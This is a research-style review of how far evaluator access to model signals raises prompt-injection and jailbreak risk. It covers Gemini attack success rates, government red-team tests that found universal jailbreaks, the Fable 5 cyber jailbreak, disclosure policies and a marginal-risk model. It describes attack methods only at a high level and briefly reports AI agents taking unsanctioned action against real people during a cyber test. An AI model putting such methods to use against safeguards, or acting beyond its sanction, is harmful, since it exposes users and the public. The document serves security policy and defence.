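An attacker with log-probabilities can still use the text-only method, so the added risk to a host is the increase in the attacker's best success rate. That rate did not rise on 2.0 Flash or 2.5 Flash. It rose by about 11 points on 2.0 Flash-Lite and doubled on 2.5 Pro, from 30.8% to 63.8%. A host that tested only 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash would therefore miss the added risk on 2.5 Pro.

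The three methods differ in more than their access, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the signal. A better test would run the same search with and without log-probabilities, as Labunets and colleagues did with their loss. A better text-only method might also close the gap on 2.5 Pro. Reporting only the best result inflates the results less here than in the Gemini fine-tuning study. Shi and colleagues chose from fewer than 20 texts per attack and tested each on 500 conversations, so luck could have added only a few points.

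The text-only attack also took only about 2,000 to 4,300 queries in the Flash tests, while the random-token attack on 2.0 Flash took more than 125,000 in one case. Shi and colleagues estimate that an attacker could build a highly successful injection against 2.0 Flash for less than $10.

Google trained Gemini 2.5 on injections that had worked against earlier models. On a set of 1,799 prompts with attacks fitted to Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% on that model to 18% on 2.5. The set involved tools that the training had not covered, so the improvement extended beyond familiar cases. But new searches against 2.5 Flash reached the much higher success rates in the table. An update like this can block most stored attacks and still leave the model vulnerable to someone who repeats the search.

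All these tests used the core model, and Shi and colleagues note that public versions of Gemini have further safeguards that affect how often attacks succeed. They also tested eight possible defences around Gemini 2.0, such as filters and added instructions, against each of the three attacks. In 16 of the 24 combinations, attacks developed against the defended model did at least as well as attacks carried over from the undefended one. In the other eight, the carried-over attacks did better. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences give the search for attacks poor feedback without making the model much safer. If so, a research interface that exposes the undefended model could sometimes help an attacker more than the same access to the defended one.

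In the calendar test, a simple defence reduced the text-only attack's success on 2.5 Flash from 94.6% to 6.2%. The defence was a warning, placed after the untrusted material, that told the model not to reveal private information. Some products could not use such a warning, because their users may want the model to share private data with people they trust. Shi and colleagues also think the warning may be too specific to their simple scenario to stop more complex attacks.

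*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives much lower rates for a 2026 model. A prompt injection from a public benchmark succeeded 3.1% and 3.6% of the time in two sets of tests. Those rates fell to 0.3% and 0.0% when the developer added a short instruction to ignore commands in retrieved material. The developer ran these tests itself, used the benchmark's standard attack, and did not search for wording that works on Beam in particular. On Gemini 2.5, old attacks succeeded 18% of the time, while a new text-only search reached 94.6% in one scenario, so a fixed attack may greatly understate how often a determined attacker with only a chat window could succeed.

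## Reports from testers given non-public access

Government testers get access to closed models that customers and most academics do not. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models under voluntary agreements with the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic described the results in September 2025. Neither mentioned giving the testers gradients or activations. Most of the extra access was to the safeguards around the models, which the experiments on open models did not include.

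### The joint tests of 2025

In May 2025, UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the testers had prototypes of the safeguards, internal policy guidance and "helpful-only" models, which lack some of the usual guardrails. They could read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off some safeguards and its account-banning system for them.

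UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some described universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests. OpenAI responded by changing the product, fixing how it enforced its policies and retraining classifiers. Tests of the whole product also revealed settings that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. Those weaknesses probably affected the public version, but OpenAI does not say which reported attacks were reproduced on the live service.

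By the end of the work, finding a universal attack that got past the full moderation system required sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. OpenAI concludes that its monitoring would probably catch a real attacker who tried to develop one. Monitoring offers much less protection against someone who gets a finished attack from a tester, because the flags came from developing the attack.

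CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped it understand how the system was built, and later attacked the released version. It found two vulnerabilities that could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The testers first thought OpenAI's other protections made the vulnerabilities useless, but then found a way around those protections. The full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day.

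This is the clearest case of testers with non-public access finding a weakness that worked on a public product. But OpenAI does not say how much the early access contributed, and a team with only the released product might have found the same weakness. Part of the weakness was in ordinary software, so the case is weak evidence on whether jailbreaks carry over to deployed models.

Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the safety classifiers that protect models such as Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes systems ranging from unprotected models to models with full safeguards. The testers also had the classifiers' scores, details of how the safeguards worked and a record of known weaknesses. They could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine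 it against increasingly strong defences.

The testers found weaknesses both before and after deployment, including several universal jailbreaks. Anthropic patched some individually, but one universal jailbreak led it to restructure its safeguards because a patch would not have stopped similar attacks. When Anthropic published the account, the testers had recently used an automated system to turn a weaker attack into another universal jailbreak, and Anthropic was still using that jailbreak to improve its defences.

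Anthropic does not say which weaknesses the testers confirmed on the public version or how many attacks from the unprotected models got past the classifiers without refinement. The latter is the transfer rate a host would most like to know. Anthropic reports that deeper access led to more sophisticated discoveries and that classifier scores helped testers refine their attacks. Hayase and colleagues' experiment with OpenAI's moderation scores makes it plausible that the scores helped, but Anthropic describes no comparison with testers who lacked them.

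The institutes' own statements add little detail. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards. NIST (2025), the standards agency that houses CAISI, confirms that the companies improved their security as a result.

### Tests with the classifiers switched off

A test with the classifiers switched off measures only the model, and the public service can perform very differently. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, share an underlying model. Fable 5 is the public version and has strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations. Anthropic reports in their system card that Mythos 5 scored far higher than an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, on tests of skills such as writing exploits (code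 that takes advantage of a software flaw). Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers detect such tasks and pass them to Opus 4.8.

Someone who tested only Mythos 5 would therefore have badly overestimated what the public could get by simply asking. But this comparison doesn't show how well Fable 5 withstands attempts to fool its classifiers.

A paired test would run the same 100 attacks with the classifiers off and then on, using the same scoring and number of tries. It would also send the plain requests to both versions as a control. If 60 attacks work with the classifiers off and 6 of those still work with them on, the classifiers stop 90% of the working attacks. Pairing also lets the host see which 6 got through and look for what they have in common.

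Nobody designed these attacks to evade the classifiers, so the testers could then have a fixed number of tries to adapt the 54 that were blocked. If 20 of the adapted attacks got through, the success rate on the protected version would rise from 6% to 26%. Anthropic's testers could work in roughly this order, so the institutes or the company may already have the data for this comparison.

With a product like Fable 5, the scorer also has to record which model replied. Otherwise a blocked request that Opus 4.8 then answered could count as a successful attack on Fable 5.

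OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* calls for outside assessments to disclose the system tested, its tools, the testing methods and the resources available. This would at least let readers distinguish a result on an unprotected model from one on the public service. Such assessments still depend on the companies' cooperation. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that UK AISI did not get to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. Later tests can still find problems, but only after the company has chosen the safeguards for launch.

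### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Before Fable 5's release on June 9, 2026, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Within days of the release, researchers at Amazon found a way to get cybersecurity information that the safeguards should have withheld.

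Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon told Anthropic about the finding and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with White House officials on June 11. The next day, the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

No published account of the discovery suggests that Amazon used internal signals or a less protected version of the model, although Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and offers its models to cloud customers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the researchers got past the safeguards by prompting the model. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, also describes a series of prompts. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes Katie Moussouris, a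 security expert who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She said the researchers had asked questions that people defending software would normally ask.

The case therefore belongs in the baseline of what people can do with text alone, though its importance even there is disputed. Axios' sources said that Amazon had reached capabilities that threatened national security. Anthropic replied that several less capable models could find the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but outsiders with Amazon's report could check the claim.

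*'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Moussouris thought nobody could meaningfully fix the weakness without making the model worse for defenders. She was partly right. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but the classifier also flags more harmless coding requests. By the time the government lifted its controls on June 30, CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong. Anthropic gives no success rates from those tests.

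### A research prompt that became a jailbreak

In August 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper was at MATS, an AI safety research programme, working on monitors that detect misbehaving AI agents. He needed realistic examples to train the monitors, so he wrote a prompt that made a model invent records of agents misbehaving. The following month, he wondered whether someone could misuse the prompt. A few hours of changes turned it into a universal jailbreak, and within about three days he had confirmed that it worked on three of four leading models without model-specific changes.

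He later tried it on 23 models from seven companies, using 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks. The nine most vulnerable models fully complied with at least 84% of the requests, while three newer Claude models fully complied with none. Another language model scored the replies, so the exact rates are uncertain, but scoring errors can't explain such large differences between models.

Barton-Cooper used only text, without deep access, and other people had already published every technique in the prompt. He had originally planned to publish the code containing the prompt, which would have given attackers most of the jailbreak without a research interface. A host can't prevent this kind of leak by limiting the signals it exposes.

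### Problems of disclosure

Barton-Cooper then had to tell the companies. In October 2025, he emailed the address xAI (now SpaceXAI) gives for safety problems and got only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that his experience is typical. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but participants must first be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants from disclosing even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless it consents.

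These agreements can stop an attack from spreading before the host fixes the weakness, but they can also keep the information from other companies whose models have the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether a participant who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may tell all of them. They would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential but let researchers describe their findings in general terms once the weakness is fixed or a set waiting period has passed.

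Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is unpaid but more open. Anyone can submit a report without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

Companies also grade the reports themselves, often by criteria they don't publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a company which advertises its resistance to attacks has a reason to call a jailbreak minor. It may also fear that written records of known weaknesses will help people sue it for negligence.

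Anthropic has worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a public severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes someone beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily attackers can obtain it. A jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero on the last measure. Most jailbreaks found through vetted research access would score zero on it until they leaked, so a host that relies on the scale needs a way to learn about leaks.

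### Leaks and real-world use

In their accounts of the 2025 tests, neither company describes an exploit leaking or being used against a public service. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention reports that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks and that the terrorist group Boko Haram has provided training in them, but do not trace either to research access.

Nolan relays a report by the news outlet Semafor that the US government suspected a China-linked group had already used the Fable 5 jailbreak Amazon found. Semafor relied on unnamed sources and could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations. Even if the suspicion was correct, the group might have found such a simple technique by itself.

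Testing has also caused harm through the behaviour of AI agents, rather than through a leaked attack. UK AISI has disclosed that agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test.

The lack of a known leak is weak evidence that leaks don't happen, because non-disclosure agreements and fear of lawsuits make leaks less likely to become public. Suppose testers had completed 30 projects with deep access and no leak had become public. If every leak became public, this record would rule out a leak rate above about 10% per project, with 95% confidence. If only one leak in ten became public, it would be consistent with a leak rate as high as 95%.

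A host might not recognise a leak either, because a stolen attack looks the same in its logs as one the user invented. It could compare suspicious requests with the attacks its testers had reported, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes doing so in its account of the joint tests. The host would also have to keep users' requests long enough to make the comparison. For Fable 5, Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks.

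## Expert ratings of the risk and proposals for evaluator access

The companies' accounts of the 2025 tests give no transfer rates, so people deciding what outside evaluators may see have relied largely on expert judgement. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert collected such judgements for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026).

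They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted some experts individually, reaching 39 people in all. The group included AI engineers, evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and policy experts, some of them from leading AI companies. Participants commented on drafts of the ratings between workshops, and they and other specialists reviewed the paper in early 2026.

Google supported the project, and Hurel and colleagues state that the paper doesn't necessarily represent Google's views. As a host, Google has an interest in the outcome, but it isn't clear which outcome it would favor. High ratings would help a host justify restricting access, whereas the paper argues for making deeper access secure enough to expand. The paper also gives no individual scores, which is a bigger problem for readers. A rating of "medium" could mean that everyone agreed, or that half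 the experts said high and half said low.

### The ratings for jailbreaks

Hurel and colleagues rated each type of access for several risks, including theft of the model, accidental exposure and jailbreaks. Their ratings for jailbreaks, a category that also includes prompt injection, were as follows:

| Type of access | What it covers | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Query and inference | Replies, the model's reasoning, scores for each possible token | High |
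| Reading internals | Activations, weights, architecture | Medium |
| Changing internals | Activations, weights (including fine-tuning), safety controls | High |
| Configuration | System prompt, environment settings | Medium |
| Training data | Datasets and training methods | Low |
| Evaluation data | Test results, known weaknesses | Medium |
| Tools and connections | Code execution, network access, filters | Medium |
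| Computing infrastructure | Servers, hardware, networks | Low |

Hurel and colleagues rate sending prompts higher than reading a model's weights because their ratings measure how much an attack depends on each kind of access. "High" means the access is a primary mechanism of the attack, which would be significantly harder without it. "Medium" means the access meaningfully helps but isn't the primary mechanism, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly or to a limited extent. Nobody can jailbreak a model without sending it a prompt, so query access must be rated high. Reading activations can help an attacker choose the prompt, but the attacker still has to send it.

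The ratings therefore measure how central each type of access is to an attack, not how much risk is added by granting it to an evaluator. Querying the production deployment is rated high, but letting an evaluator do it adds almost no risk because the public already can. Reading internals is rated lower but could add more risk, since the public doesn't have that access. A host that used the ratings to decide which access to grant first could easily get the order wrong.

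The categories are also too broad for that decision. Query access includes plain replies and token scores, which can be used to calculate log-probabilities, so its rating doesn't help a host decide whether to show log-probabilities. The paper's definition of white-box access includes gradients, but its descriptions of reading and changing internals don't list them. Fine-tuning counts as changing internals, although Labunets and colleagues used Gemini's fine-tuning service only to read a loss.

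The high rating for changing internals needs a different qualification. Hurel and colleagues' examples are fine-tuning that undoes safety training, removing safety features, and inserting ways to bypass them. Elsewhere they call such changes "model manipulation" and distinguish them from jailbreaks, which leave the model unchanged. They add that manipulation affects all later users, which is true if an evaluator can edit the model everyone uses, but not on a service like NDIF, where users edit a private copy.

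A jailbreak that leaks from an evaluator's laptop could also fall under three other headings in the ratings, each with a different rating. The spread of usable jailbreaks through query access gets a medium rating as a route to real-world harm. Unintended disclosure of weaknesses through query access gets a low rating as accidental exposure, but accidental exposure of evaluation findings gets a high one.

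Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and open to change, and they say that some of the threats are hypothetical, partly because companies hold evidence that outsiders can't see. The ratings work reasonably well as a checklist of what could go wrong, but a host can't use them to estimate how much more often attacks would succeed.

### The case for deeper access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors with only text access will miss too much. A model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. They can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. A company that knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. With white-box access, auditors can search for attacks using gradients, examine how the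 model produces a bad answer, and use fine-tuning to look for dormant abilities.

To limit the risk, Casper and colleagues suggest "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any computation on the model but can't copy its weights. According to their comparison, this allows every technique that full access does, including gradient-based attacks. An auditor could still keep the text of an attack, however. They also discuss secure research environments and legal agreements, which are more relevant to that problem because they can restrict what auditors take away or pass on.

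The benefit of white-box audits and the danger of a leak both depend partly on whether attacks found with gradients work on the public version. If they usually do, auditors are finding real weaknesses, and anyone who got hold of their notes could exploit them. If they rarely do, a leak does little harm, but auditors also learn less about what the public can do today. Their tests might still indicate a risk from attacks that nobody has found yet, as Che and colleagues' fine-tuning tests did for models that had undergone unlearning.

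Bucknall and Trager started with what researchers need, drawing on 66 safety papers and interviews with 12 researchers. Only six of the papers relied solely on a company's API, and none of those six was among the 44 on alignment or interpretability.

The research interface they propose would provide token scores, fine-tuning, families of related models, more information about each model, and old versions that stay available after the public switches to newer ones. This core list does not include gradients or activations. They found gradients essential for some work on robustness (how well models withstand attacks and unfamiliar inputs), but their review included only seven papers on that subject.

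The risks Bucknall and Trager discuss are the spread of dangerous capabilities and trade secrets to other developers. They mainly propose giving deeper access only to more trusted researchers, and only as much as each project needs. This would also reduce the number of people who could leak an attack.

### Three levels of evaluator access

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) tried to give companies and evaluators a common vocabulary. Their access levels, AL1 to AL3, describe how much model access, information and time evaluators get. The differences in model access matter most for attacks.

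| Level | Access to the model | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Text only, with checkpoints, the model's reasoning, versions without refusal training, and the option to switch classifiers off | Minor updates or models that pose low systemic risk |
| AL2 | AL1 plus log-probabilities, fine-tuning, sampling settings and classifier responses | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | AL2 plus full activations, gradients and classifiers, and fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines | Larger jumps, especially if the decision to release depends on the results |

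AL1 counts as black-box access but gives an evaluator much more access than the public has. Hurel and colleagues adopted the same three labels but put the model's raw reasoning and the system prompt at AL2. A contract that grants "AL1" access would therefore need to list what that access includes.

Under this scheme, evaluators would get the deepest access to the most capable models. That makes sense if the main fear is overlooking a dangerous ability, but a leaked attack would also do the most harm on those models.

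Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators who can fine-tune a model or study its classifiers could learn ways around its safeguards, and that these methods would help attackers if leaked. They judge that companies can probably manage the security risks with controlled interfaces, confidentiality agreements and practices from other industries that undergo inspections, and that AL2 is unlikely to pose significant risks. That judgement is plausible for theft of the weights, which are large files that never have to leave the company's servers, but less convincing for leaks of a jailbreak short enough to remember.

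According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluators had tried AL3 (white-box) access on a closed model as of January 2026.

In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) describe 12 scenarios for what could go wrong when evaluators work remotely. They rate each by the skill and resources it requires and by how deliberate it is. An accidentally published access key is at the bottom of both scales, and espionage by a state is at the top. A disgruntled contractor needs few resources but a strong motive.

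Most of the scenarios involve outsiders breaking in or secrets about the model leaking, and none involves an evaluator's attack being used on the public model. Many of Tlaie and Farrell's safeguards therefore protect information about the model, for example by encrypting its data or by adding noise to published results so that nobody can work backwards to the training data. These measures do little about a jailbreak, because the sensitive text is the input, which the evaluator wrote and the company has no need to hide from them.

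### The case against

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It claims that this access avoids some of the risks of deeper access, and that the results are sure to reflect how the system behaves in practice. The second claim holds only when auditors test the production deployment itself, with its safeguards on. The paper also discusses when auditors need deeper access.

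Google made a blunter statement in 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI law. Casper and colleagues quote it as saying there would "always be better methods" of checking an AI system than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. They call the claim unsubstantiated. It was also about source code, so it has little bearing on whether a host should share gradients or log-probabilities.

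Hosts have made a stronger case through their actions. OpenAI restricted log-probabilities, and Google changed its Gemini fine-tuning service after learning of an attack that used the loss values it reported. A host could argue from these cases that deep access makes attacks easier to find, that nobody can withdraw an attack once it is published, and that the public bears the harm if evaluators are careless. Evaluators might also be able to reach their main findings with text alone, given enough effort.

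This argument is strongest against offering gradients on the current public model to anyone who registers. It is weaker against giving them to a few vetted evaluators, because fewer people could leak an attack and the host would know who they were. Any estimate of the added risk should also account for how well attackers already do without deep access, as Google's text-only attacks on Gemini showed. If evaluators miss a weakness because they had only text access, an attacker may find it later and have no reason to report it.

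### The EU Code of Practice and the September 2026 pledges

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. According to Hurel and colleagues, companies that sign the Code commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Where appropriate, this access covers the model's internal parts and versions without safety measures.

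Charnock and colleagues explain that the Code accepts three standards for what counts as "appropriate": best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. They match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3, and treat AL1 as the minimum. On their reading, a company could meet the minimum without showing evaluators log-probabilities or gradients. But they acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation and that following best practice won't necessarily be enough to comply.

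Other terms are more specific. Evaluators should get at least 20 business days for most tests, whereas UK AISI and the research organisation Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Companies have to provide the versions with the fewest safety measures, along with the models' reasoning, for monitoring after release. Evaluators also have to check whether safeguards withstand attacks.

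Together, these terms make evaluators more likely to find attacks on unprotected models and give them more time to adapt those attacks to the safeguards. But a longer test before release can make the findings less relevant. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much during the 20 days that the tested version differs from the released one.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies embed outside evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

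How this affects attacks depends on what the evaluators may see and where they work. If they use the company's own computers on its premises, this would be close to the on-site evaluations that Tlaie and Farrell prefer. They thought it would be hard to require these internationally, because governments might fear espionage, but suggested that voluntary ones could come first. Working on-site would reduce the risk from stolen remote logins and let the company control which files leave the building, though it couldn't control what evaluators remember.

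Embedded evaluators might also stay long enough to try the same attack on a research copy, the public version and the next update, which would be hard to do with a week of remote access. The pledges would be much less help to the academics Bucknall and Trager interviewed, who need access for their own projects and don't work inside an AI company.

### How far the positions rest on measured transfer

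Neither the RUSI ratings nor any of the four proposals for deeper access measures how often attacks found through such access work in production. Hurel and colleagues say the citations in their matrix indicate how strong the evidence is. For jailbreaks through query access, they cite a 2023 paper by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt on why safety training fails. For reading internals, they cite a paper by Casper and colleagues that reviews other people's work and argues for more access. For changing internals, they cite Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of an open Llama 2 model by fine-tuning it, not by prompting.

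The documents are also less independent than they look. Bucknall is a co-author of Casper and colleagues' paper, and Casper and Tlaie are both co-authors of Charnock and colleagues' paper. Hurel and colleagues thank Trager and Marius Hobbhahn, another of Casper's co-authors, for contributing to the RUSI project. Such overlap is unsurprising in a small field, but it means that when several of these papers agree that safeguards can contain the risk, the agreement comes partly from the same people.

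There is better evidence for the benefits of deeper access than for the size of the risk. Charnock and colleagues can cite Che and colleagues' experiments on dozens of models to support their claim that access to internals makes testing more robust. But they support their claim that the security risks are probably manageable only with analogies to other industries and safeguards that companies could adopt. Google's 2021 statement, which supports the opposing case, also came with no data. The closest measurements of the risk are still those that Labunets and colleagues made on Gemini.

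## How a host can decide which signals to expose

Before exposing a signal, a host needs to compare the harm that access would add with the harm it would help prevent. Ratings like those in the RUSI matrix measure neither. A host can estimate the added harm, or marginal risk, as

R = (s₁ − s₀) × q × H.

In this formula, s₁ is the production success rate of an attack found with the signal. s₀ is the best rate attackers can reach without the signal, including with attacks they develop by querying the public model or working on open models. q is the chance that someone with access misuses or leaks the attack. H is the harm attackers would do before the host repairs the weakness, if every attempt succeeded.

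On the other hand, people with access may find weaknesses that the host can fix before attackers use them. They may also do research that nobody could do with text alone.

### A worked example

Suppose a leaked attack attracts 200 production attempts a day, of which 19% succeed with the signal (the chained estimate from the theory section) and 12% succeed without it. The signal then adds 0.07 × 200 × 3 = 42 successful attempts if the host takes 3 days to repair the weakness, and 840 if the repair takes 60 days.

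These numbers are invented, but both repair times are realistic. OpenAI took at most one business day to fix the weakness that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, while Google took about four and a half months to change its Gemini fine-tuning service.

Suppose also that each team or account has a 1% chance per year of misusing or leaking an attack. With 50 vetted teams, the chance that at least one does so in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%. With 2,000 accounts on an open sign-up service, it is practically certain. Using 1% for both understates the open service's risk, because anyone planning an attack can sign up.

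Using the chance of at least one leak makes sense if everyone finds the same attack and one repair stops it. If each leak involves a different attack that needs its own repair, the host should use the expected number of leaks, which is 0.5 a year for the vetted teams and 20 for the open service. The table shows the extra successful attempts per year under each assumption.

| Who has access | Repair time | Everyone finds the same attack | Every leak is a different attack |
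|---|---|---|---|
| 50 vetted teams | 3 days | 17 | 21 |
| 50 vetted teams | 60 days | 332 | 420 |
| 2,000 open accounts | 3 days | 42 | 840 |
| 2,000 open accounts | 60 days | 840 | 16,800 |

If everyone finds the same attack, repair time affects the risk most, changing it twentyfold, while opening the service to everyone raises it only about two and a half times. If people find different attacks, opening the service raises the risk fortyfold.

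However, repair time affects the decision much less than it affects the size of the risk, because slow repairs also make early discoveries more valuable. Suppose people with access find n weaknesses a year that other testers would have missed, and the host fixes them before attackers find them. Each one would otherwise have given attackers a 12% success rate until the host repaired it. If λ is the expected number of leaks per year and T the repair time in days, access prevents more harm than it adds when

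n × s₀ × 200 × T > λ × (s₁ − s₀) × 200 × T,

which simplifies to n > λ(s₁ − s₀)/s₀. The repair time cancels out. The vetted teams would need to find 0.29 such weaknesses a year, or about one every three and a half years. The open service would need to find about 12 a year.

The number of separate leaks changes this decision most, but the gain from the signal also matters, and it varies a lot between models. In Google's tests, log-probabilities did not improve on the best text-only attack against two Gemini models but added 33 points on Gemini 2.5 Pro. With a 33-point gain in the example, the vetted teams would need to find about 1.4 weaknesses a year to offset the added risk. If the signal gave attackers no gain, exposing it would add no risk.

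The repair time cancels out only if the host repairs leaked attacks as fast as it repairs attacks that outsiders discover, and if harm builds up steadily. An attack that helps someone make a biological weapon could do most of its harm on the first day. A quick repair would prevent little of that harm, so the host would have to rely on preventing leaks.

The gain also depends on how many tries production allows. With ten independent tries at each request, the success rates in the example rise to 72% without the signal and 88% with it. With thirty tries, they rise to 98% and almost 100%. A host that lets attackers retry freely therefore loses most of the protection it would get from hiding the signal.

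The calculation leaves out research that needs the signal but doesn't lead to a repair. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post, argues that outsiders should have the same model access as a company's own staff, partly so that they could direct billions of dollars' worth of AI labour towards making things go well. That is a reason to let outsiders use the strongest models, which doesn't require showing them gradients. A better guide for individual signals is Bucknall and Trager's principle of "minimal sufficient access", under which researchers get what their project needs and no more.

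### Comparing the signals

Most automated searches for attacks depend on a loop in which the attacker changes a text and gets back a number showing whether the new version is closer to working. Restrictions that break this loop hinder attackers but do little harm to research that doesn't depend on the loop.

Researchers use log-probabilities to measure behaviour that is too rare to observe by sampling. If a model gives a dangerous reply once in 10,000 tries, a researcher would need about 10,000 samples to see it once, but could calculate the rate immediately from log-probabilities. Charnock and colleagues also expect log-probabilities to give more accurate estimates of a model's abilities. Attackers use them to rank candidate texts. The best compromise is probably to report only an average over a set of prompts. In a set of 100, raising the probability of one reply from 1% to 3% moves the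 average log-probability by only about 0.011. The host would have to reject sets of near-identical prompts, because their average is close to the value for a single prompt. Showing only the few most likely tokens is a worse compromise, because Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion's attack needed the log-probability of just one opening word.

Developers need the training loss to see whether fine-tuning is going well, but it also gives attackers nearly the same ranking of candidate attacks as deeper access would. Google restricts this signal by setting a minimum step size and reporting losses for groups of examples, which still leaves developers with a usable training curve. However, Labunets and colleagues note that datasets of different sizes call for different step sizes, so a single minimum will suit some projects badly.

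Gradients help researchers find backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. They can also show which parts of an input influenced a decision, for example whether a model relied on someone's sex. Tlaie and Farrell recommend both uses for outside evaluators. If attackers already have log-probabilities, gradients mostly reduce the number of queries they need. A host could return one influence score for each word in the input instead of the full gradient. An attacker would then learn which words matter but not what to replace them with. These scores would be enough for many studies of bias, but of little use for studying how well models resist attacks, since those researchers need to run the attacks themselves.

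Reading activations lets researchers study how a model represents ideas. Tlaie and Farrell describe probes that estimate how often a model makes things up, and sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features that people can interpret. But attackers can also use activations to find text that suppresses refusal. To prevent this, the host could train and run a researcher's probe on its own servers and return only the probe's accuracy over a whole dataset. Hiding some layers would help less, because in *Refusal Before Decoding* probes on early layers were enough to halve AutoDAN's search time.

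Researchers steer a model, meaning they change its activations, to test what causes its answers. If removing a feature changes the answer, the model was probably using it. Steering gives an attacker no text to paste into the deployed model, so the main danger is that someone uses the altered model's replies directly. The host can filter those replies or, for a study of refusal, report only whether the model refused. A host mainly worried about attacks on its public model could therefore reasonably offer filtered steering before log-probabilities for individual texts. It could also compute the steering vector itself from two sets of example prompts, so that researchers never see the activations.

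Evaluators fine-tune a model to find out what it could do without its refusals, or to check whether training it for a new task makes it less safe. An attacker with the same access can use an altered copy of the model and, if the service reports it, see the loss. The host can keep the copy in an isolated environment, filter its outputs and delete it when the project ends. Strict checks on the training data would probably hinder research more than these measures, because many evaluators need to train on harmful examples.

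### What each control stops

A control can stop someone from finding an attack, taking it away, or using it in production. Taking it away is the hardest to prevent. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "copy problem" and argues that running a model through an interface solves it for the weights, but it can't solve it for an attack, because the researcher wrote the attack's text.

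| Control | Finding an attack | Taking it away | Using it in production | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarser or averaged values | Hinders | No effect | No effect | Google adopted grouped losses, but noisy losses had still guided a search |
| Limits on settings | Blocks some routes | No effect | No effect | Google's minimum step size |
| Older or separate checkpoint | No effect | No effect | Hinders | Tests on Gemini versions and fine-tuned open models |
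| Fixed menu of operations | Blocks if no operation scores a chosen text | No effect | No effect | No direct test |
| Logging | Deters | Deters | Hinders if the host matches texts | OpenAI's account of the joint tests |
| Vetting | Fewer attackers | Fewer leaks | No effect | No measured leak rates |
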